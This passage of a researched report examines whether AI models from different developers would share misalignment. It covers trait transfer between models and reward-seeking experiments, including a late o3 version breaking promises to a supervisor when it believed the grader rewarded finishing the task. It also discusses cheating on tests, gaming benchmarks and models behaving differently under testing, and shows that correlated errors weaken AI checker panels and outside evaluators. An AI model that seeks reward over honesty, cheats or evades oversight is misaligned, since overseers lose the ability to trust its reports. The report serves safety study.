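| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly than between copies of one model. Ordinary text may carry them better than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after researchers had filtered it.

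The effect may also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 98 per cent of its answers when those instructions matched the ones in its training, but in only 13 per cent when there were none, compared with 9 per cent before training. Tang and colleagues, however, saw traits transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. Neither result settles what would happen in the training of a leading model.

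On this evidence, subliminal learning is most likely to spread a fault within a model family, for instance when a developer trains a new version on an older version's answers. That fits Hubinger's point about early systems helping to build later ones, but it gives less reason to expect the same fault in rivals' models. Suppose ten systems belong to three families, and each family has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one system is aligned is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. If each of the ten systems had an independent 10 per cent chance, it would be 65 per cent.

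### Training that rewards the same motive

Developers could also produce the same fault without sharing any data. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a model tasks, scores its attempts with an automated grader, and strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. A model can score well by trying to do what the developer wants, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call the second approach reward-seeking, and it looks identical to the first as long as the grader rewards the right things.

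To distinguish a model that follows its developer's wishes from one that seeks reward, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model follows its developer's wishes, and the second should keep it more often if the model seeks reward.

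They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run:

| Version | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it expected honesty to earn a high score. The researchers saw a similar trend across 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leaders, while its preferences among the other authorities changed little. These versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

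Reward-seeking is a plausible shared cause of misalignment because paying attention to the grader helps with almost any task, and all the leading developers are doing more reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well. Training on one kind of task strengthens only that task's trick, but training on any of the 100 strengthens the habit of working out what the grader rewards. The habit can therefore become more common than the tricks even if it was rare at the start.

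Until recently, most arguments of this kind were qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. A trait may also become more common without earning any reward itself. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), traits that tended to accompany high-scoring actions became more common, and traits that accompanied low-scoring ones became rarer. If two developers reward the same kinds of work, their systems might therefore develop some of the same side effects.

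The same pressure need not produce the same result, though. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour will spread during reinforcement learning with an equation inspired by population genetics:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour, and L is the logarithm of the odds, π/(1 − π). The advantage, g, is how much better those answers score than the alternatives, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. If π is 0, the behaviour can't spread, because there is nothing to reward.

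Suppose two developers' methods favour a behaviour equally strongly, but one model starts by showing it in 10 per cent of its answers and the other in 1 per cent. If g stays constant, the second model shows the behaviour in only about 1.2 per cent of its answers by the time the first shows it in half. The second model needs about eight times as much training as the first to reach that point. One developer's model could therefore have a serious fault for a while that its rival's model rarely shows, but both models end up with the fault if both developers keep training for long enough.

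### How much developers' models differ

Signs of reward-seeking have appeared in models from several developers, but not to the same degree. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5 per cent of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it had not mentioned. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. These results measure different things, so they can't show which company's models seek reward more.

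The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made a more direct comparison. It tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against misalignment being shared across all AI systems, but it comes from one person's course project. Olmo 3 may also have had too little reinforcement learning to develop the habit, in which case more training could still produce it.

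*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measured reward-seeking in two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to cheat on tests. The difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and far less in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Redwood already thought that the Kimi model had learned to cheat less thoroughly, so the gap between the models is better evidence about how well the training worked than about the two developers.

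Chance can matter as well. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained 60 copies of one small model on the same prompts in the same order and let each copy choose its own rewards. The results differed widely. Some copies said they were a different company's model, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. This supports Shah's view that later training can change a great deal. But nothing in Zhong's experiment encouraged the copies to behave alike, whereas real developers all reward things like working code. Other research has found that repeated training runs give more similar results as networks get larger, which favours Hubinger's view.

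Even if most advanced systems became reward-seekers, they would not necessarily share a goal. Each would seek a high score from its own grader and gain nothing from another system's high score. Shah thought this kind of self-interest could divide even identical systems. The systems could still fail in the same circumstances without any agreement between them. If ten companies' systems all stopped being careful whenever they thought nobody would check, all ten would be unreliable at the same time.

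Whether misalignment would come without warning, as Hubinger fears, also depends on what the systems want. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker wants a high score on its current task. It has no reason to behave well for years while waiting for an opportunity, so its faults should show up early and often. But Redwood Research argues that training could just as plausibly produce related motives with different risks. A system that wanted influence over later training, for example, would have a reason to wait.

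## Using AI systems to check one another

If AI systems have different faults, one can catch another's mistakes. Developers already use models to grade test answers, filter training data, score other models' work during training and watch for bad behaviour after release. Models do these jobs faster and more cheaply than people, and as models improve, their mistakes become harder for people to spot.

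Using one AI system to check another works only if the two make mistakes on different cases. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody investigates.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make ordinary software more reliable in a similar way. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. One faulty version does no harm as long as most of the others are right.

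Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985; journal version 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more.

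Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 cases in a million. But two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, groups of three programs failed on about 40 cases in a million, where a group fails if at least two of its members do. With independent failures, we would expect about 1.5 (3 × 0.0007², times a million). Voting therefore made the software about 17 times as reliable, instead of nearly 500 times.

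Many of the faults behind the joint failures were in different parts of the program and looked unrelated. The programs failed together because one difficult input could trigger different faults in several of them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, objected that the students hadn't developed their programs rigorously enough. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in his group's experiments, at least in the cases where the group had published failure rates. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities also found that failures weren't independent. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the assumption of independence was false for the problem they had studied, not that voting was useless.

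In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 trial cases. On the million further cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

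Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Using another company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65 per cent failed on exactly the same cases when the programs came from the same agent system, compared with 55 per cent when they came from different systems.

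Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which would have been about 173 without it. The 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the trial never failed, so anyone who had known to choose Codex would not have needed voting.

### AI judges favour models like themselves

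Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models affects their usefulness as checkers. They measured similarity with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3 per cent, so they would agree on 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, they exceed chance agreement by 14.7 points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a score of 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence, so two models that divide their probability between the same two options don't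 count as in complete disagreement when they choose different ones.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. The judges did not have the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent.

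Goel and colleagues found that all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Excluding a judge's own answers therefore doesn't make a ranking fair. A likely reason is that a judge can't detect mistakes it would make itself, though the study shows only a correlation between similarity and high marks.

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In 12 pairings, Goel and colleagues used a small model's answers to train a larger one on 15 language tasks. The larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the small model's 79.2 per cent. It gained more on tasks where the two models had been less alike.

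Part of the gain came from knowledge that only the small model had. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the small model answered correctly but the larger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the small model's answers instead, the larger model got 42 per cent of these questions right.

Models that differ are therefore more useful to each other, but Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the increase in similarity, which Kim and colleagues also found.

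### How often two checkers miss the same thing

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much the similarity of two checkers matters compared with their accuracy. They define **false agreement** as the share of false claims that both checkers accept as true. If the checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then:

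false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. For two checkers that each accept 10 per cent of false claims, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Overlap by chance | Extra overlap | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.26 | 1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 1% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
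| 1 | 1% | 9% | 10% |

False agreement can never be higher than the error rate of the better checker, because both have to be wrong.

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiment. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of true and false claims, about subjects such as arithmetic, popular misconceptions and film reviews. They read each model's verdict in two ways. One was its ordinary yes-or-no answer. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that they trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true. They used two kinds of probe:

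| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated. But false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with the first probe and rose slightly with the second.

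Part of the explanation is that some families contributed only one model, and those models were less accurate. They appeared only in mixed pairs, so the mixed pairs made more mistakes. When Gorbett and colleagues left these models out, false agreement was the same for both kinds of pair with the logistic probe and still about a point lower for mixed pairs with the mass-mean probe.

The other reason is that correlation caused only about half of the false agreement. The rest arose because the checkers wrongly accepted so many claims that they would often have accepted the same ones by chance, and using models from different families does not prevent that. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, a much wider spread than between the family averages, so a developer can infer little about how well a particular pair will work from the fact that its models come from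 different families.

After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' ordinary answers to accept as many claims as the probes did, false agreement was 13.3 per cent for the answers and 9.1 per cent for the mass-mean probes. Nearly all the improvement came from the probes making fewer errors, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on correct labels and gave the models no such help.

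### What contradictions can prove

Measuring false agreement normally requires the right answers, which people often don't have when they need a checker. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without those answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is.

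Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the test proves six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so their answers don't prove a shared error. For example, if both accept that 61 is more than 72 and reject that it is less, their answers look just like confident, correct agreement.

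The test therefore gives a minimum for the share of accepted claims that are false, but no useful maximum. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims two models jointly accepted were false, and the test could certify 2 to 11 per cent as false. It works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones people would most like to use. The two claims in each pair must also be proper opposites, because if both are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

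Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which agreed claims were false. One method that needed no further labels was to review the claims the probes were least certain about. In the least certain tenth, 23 per cent were false, compared with 10 per cent of all agreed claims. Reading both models together worked no better than reading the better one alone, and the most effective detector was a more accurate probe.

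### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more checkers runs into the same limit as adding more banks to the valuation example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had judged each pair of sentences, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

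The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of independent systems, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

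Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges of the same accuracy. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most similar pairs, led by Claude and Gemini, each combined judges from different companies, and a panel of the best judge from each family was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes.

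Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on sentences where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test that asked them to choose the better of two answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even stronger correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They compared several panels on two tasks, one about the general quality of answers and one about safety:

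| Panel | Effective votes, quality | Majority correct, quality | Effective votes, safety | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| Five small open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On quality, the panel with the fewest effective votes did best, because each of its three members was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap, so a panel of inaccurate judges can have many effective votes if their errors differ. On safety, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed panel came first. That lead is small for a test of 300 comparisons, but it is what we would expect if variety helps most when the judges are about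 equally good.

### A different checker or a better one

Gorbett and colleagues' formula can be used to compare the two ways to improve a check. In the next table, the model and its original checker have the same error rate and a correlation of 0.36. The developer can switch either to an equally accurate checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, or to one that makes half as many errors but has the same correlation as the original.

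| Original error rate | False agreement now | With a different family | With half the checker's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 0.37% | 0.27% | 0.26% |

The more accurate checker is clearly better when mistakes are common, but when they are rare, two models almost never err together by chance, and using a checker from a different family helps about as much as halving the checker's errors. Gorbett and colleagues' finding that families hardly matter may therefore not hold for much more accurate models. This depends on the table's assumption that a change of family lowers the correlation as much for those models as it did in their experiment. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different developers and 0.40 among the three Gemini models, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

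A weaker model can also be a useful checker if its mistakes differ from those of the model it checks, but it raises more false alarms. In Hossain and colleagues' test of answer quality, leading models were wrong on average 11 per cent of the time and small open-weight ones 34 per cent, and the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. By the formula, a leading model and a small checker would both be wrong in about 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for two leading models from different developers. But the small checker would wrongly object in about 29 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent for a leading one. The small checker makes sense only if a missed error would be very serious and someone has time to review the objections.

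A second developer's model is most useful for checking for faults that arise inside one company. For example, the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o too agreeable would not have changed another developer's model. Traits that pass from an older model to its successor through training data also spread much less easily to unrelated models. The experiments in this section mostly concern wrong answers to questions that every developer's models find difficult, so they may understate how much a second developer helps with faults specific to one company. They also don't test whether a checker would notice that another model was pursuing the wrong aim.

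Combining models can't correct every mistake, because no voting method can choose a correct answer that none of the models has given. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The figure comes from only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

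Multiple-choice tests can hide failures shared by every model, because when 67 models guess among a few options, at least one will probably be right by luck. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7 per cent of them.

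## Public oversight of few or many developers

When AI models all miss the same fault, people may still find it by examining how developers train and use the models. This is easier when there are fewer developers, but each developer then has more power to refuse examination, and the public has fewer alternatives when one does.

### Inspecting developers from the inside

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons that isn't enough. A model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it.

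Inspectors therefore need to work inside each company, which limits how many companies they can cover, because few people have the necessary expertise. Placing six inspectors at each developer would take 24 people for four developers and 282 for all 47 in the OECD's count. Most of those 47 don't train the most capable models, though, so inspectors could concentrate on the handful that do.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought in such inspectors in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

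A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and safety practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
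| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; limits on publishing what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
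| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the terms in the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for access, but it doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about internal-only models. This is a serious limit, since some of the worst risks may arise before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

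Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees say only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency". METR has a similar right at Anthropic, which is how the public knows that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can tell that evidence is missing, but they can't judge that evidence themselves.

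Competition seems to have helped bring about these arrangements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised similar access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Altman spoke after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, so public alarm probably mattered too.

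OpenAI's programme then fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its own. Critics could compare OpenAI's programme with Anthropic's, which they couldn't have done if there were only one developer.

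Neither programme gives inspectors legal power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. This is a strong objection to relying on METR alone. Still, METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation, so an evaluator without formal authority can have some influence.

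### When developers share an inspector

METR works at both companies. Earlier in the year it had also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Oversight can therefore become concentrated in a few organizations even if many companies develop AI.

A shared evaluator can compare developers and look for the same fault in all their models, but it may miss that fault in every one. Suppose a certain kind of deception has a 20 per cent chance of fooling any one evaluator. If four developers use four evaluators whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that it fools all four is 0.16 per cent. If all four developers use the same evaluator, and its mistakes depend only on its methods, the chance is 20 per cent.

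An evaluator with access to several developers is also an attractive target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when few people understand the work. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down. Adding developers wouldn't solve these problems, and might make them worse by spreading the same few evaluators more thinly. More evaluators would help, especially if someone other than the developers chose and paid them.

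### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the West merged its leading AI projects into one, which would be the most extreme way to have few developers.

The main attraction of a single project is that it would reduce racing between developers. Suppose two developers could each spend three more months on safety tests. Each would prefer that both did, but a developer that waits alone may lose its customers to the other, so neither waits. A single project wouldn't have this problem, although teams inside it might still compete.

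Forethought doubts that the gain would be large, because regulators could require the tests from both developers. Competition can also improve safety if rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or try to sell safer products. But customers will choose safer products only if they can recognise them, and a hidden wrong aim is much harder to notice than a rude answer.

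A merger might also change the race with China. If the United States is six months ahead and pooling its chips extends the lead to twelve, it could later pause for up to a year without falling behind. But China might pool its own chips in response, which could return the lead to six months with both countries moving faster. Pausing might also be politically difficult if the merged project had been justified as a way to beat China.

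The effects of concentration on safety spending and security are less clear. A single project would have more money to spend on safety than any one of several competing projects, and price competition would widen that gap. In the earlier example of chatbot subscriptions, halving the number of developers doubled what each had left after running costs. But a richer developer doesn't have to spend the extra money on safety. Having a single project would also mean fewer systems to protect from theft, but thieves would have a much stronger reason to attack them.

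Forethought's main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western rival with the knowledge and motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best models for itself, because it wouldn't need to sell them to keep up with competitors. It would also work more closely with the US government, making the government less independent of the project.

Developing advanced AI in a single project could make a coup easier. Someone inside the project might train its AI to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would be able to discover it. Rules could require the project to share its models and submit to checks, but a powerful project could ignore rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. In the worst case, the project could become a world government in practice, as MacAskill describes.

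Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but is very uncertain. It is more confident that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

This verdict depends especially on Forethought's assumptions that governments could regulate racing and secure several projects, and that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent, which is lower than many others estimate. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely, and that only a single project could slow down in time, might reasonably prefer to have just one.

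### Many powers and the risk of conflict

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, makes a broader case for several powers in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. Part of her case is about the risks within a single dominant organisation, whose values could become permanent even if much of the world rejects them. The struggle to lead it would attract and reward ruthless people. A deceptive AI might also fool it more easily, because one organisation would put less effort into testing than many would together.

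Duettmann also argues that trying to create a single power could start a war. If a nuclear state believed a rival's project was about to become unbeatable, it might attack first. This danger comes before anyone has won, so it counts against the attempt even if the final result would be safe.

Duettmann also lists the dangers of having many powers. More people would have access to AI that could help them make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Any of the powers might try to take over, and all of them might keep racing even though each would prefer to stop. Another danger is the long war between AI systems that worries Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein.

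One proposed remedy is to let AI systems negotiate for people and check each other's promises. If two systems could read each other's code, each might be able to confirm in advance that the other would keep an agreement. This is plausible for simple programs, but researchers can't yet reliably tell what a large neural network will do by reading its parameters.

Duettmann claims only that people have neglected futures with many powers, not that such futures are safer or more likely. The list of dangers supports that claim, but judging which future is safer would require an estimate of how likely each danger is. The answer also depends on how similar the powers are, since ten powers that use the same model might all fall for the same deception.

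### Agreements between competitors

A few developers can agree on limits more easily than many can. If each has to check on every other, five developers form 10 pairs and 47 form 1,081. But even when there are few developers, the most important ones may not sign an agreement.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

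Those five companies are all American. According to the OECD, nearly all leading models come from the United States or China, so limits on American developers alone would not cover some of their most important competitors.

Agreements among developers to slow down could conflict with competition law, which normally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell. Suppose four developers agree to delay their next models by six months. They may want to allow time for safety tests or to avoid spending $1 billion each on training. Either way, customers wait six months, and the developers can keep charging for their old models.

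Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow AI development. Chen warns that this lets the largest developers present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2 per cent of a developer's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent if it earns $100 million. Twenty-six state attorneys general have asked Congress for safety laws that don't protect the leading companies from competition.

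Governments could reduce the conflict by setting the limit themselves, so that rivals don't have to agree on it privately. They could also exempt developers whose models are too weak to be dangerous. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve the training of any significantly more capable model. That would restrain several developers at once, but the body would also attract lobbying.

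Someone also has to check that developers keep their promises. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Cotra warns that the science of verification lags behind the discussion of it, because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

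### Policies that change the number or the similarity

Most competition policies act on the number of developers and have mixed effects on how similar their models are. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore only partly right to argue that more competition among developers would stop the American AI industry from becoming a "digital monoculture".

| Policy | Number of developers | Similarity of models |
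|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | Keeps owners separate | Helps only if both would have kept training different models |
| Cheaper access to computing power | Lets more developers train their own models | May fall, unless they use the same data and methods |
| Interoperability (products that work together) | Makes it easier to switch to a newcomer | Little direct effect |
| Open weights | More companies can offer a good model | May rise, if many build on the same base |
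| Testing for shared errors | No direct effect | Shows where models fail together |
| Funding varied training methods | May support some extra developers | Should fall, perhaps at some cost in ability |
| A second supplier for critical services | Creates demand for a rival | Helps only if the suppliers' errors differ |

Merger control shows why the two effects need separate measurements. If two developers with 10 per cent of the market each merge, the HHI by owner rises by 200 points. The HHI by family doesn't change if both had built on the same base model, but it also rises by 200 if they had trained separate models and the buyer withdraws one, moving its customers to the other. A competition authority that looked only at owners would treat both cases alike.

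Merger rules can miss deals that aren't formally takeovers, such as Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff. The OECD recommends examining partnerships as well as acquisitions. It also warns that acting early may discourage innovation, while acting late may leave a few companies too well established to challenge.

Some remedies for concentrated power would make models more alike. Forethought suggests limiting a leading developer's advantage by making it sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. More companies could then keep up, but many of them might build on the same model. Similarly, a single public project could train a base model and let private companies fine-tune it. That would spread control over how the model is used, but the fine-tuned versions would all belong to one model family.

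Cheaper computing power is a more promising way to increase variety, because newcomers can use it to train different models from scratch. CSET recommends encouraging competition among companies that provide computing power. A government could also attach conditions to subsidised computing power, such as using different data or training methods, though the resulting models might be less capable.

Requiring hospitals, banks and power grids to have a second AI supplier is the most direct protection against a shared failure. Two companies may sell the same model under different names, so the regulator would need to test both suppliers' models on the same cases and measure how often they fail together. One advantage of a shared inspector is that, with access to several developers, it would be well placed to run these tests.

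Safety standards can also make models less varied. If a regulator requires every developer to use the same training method, or publishes one test that every model must pass, developers will train for the same target. Their models might then learn the same way to pass without becoming safer. Cotra says it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

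A common standard can still remove a known fault from every model at once, much as one fix to a shared browser engine protects several browsers. Regulators could preserve more variety among models by setting a maximum failure rate and letting each developer choose how to meet it. They would also need to keep some tests secret and change them regularly.
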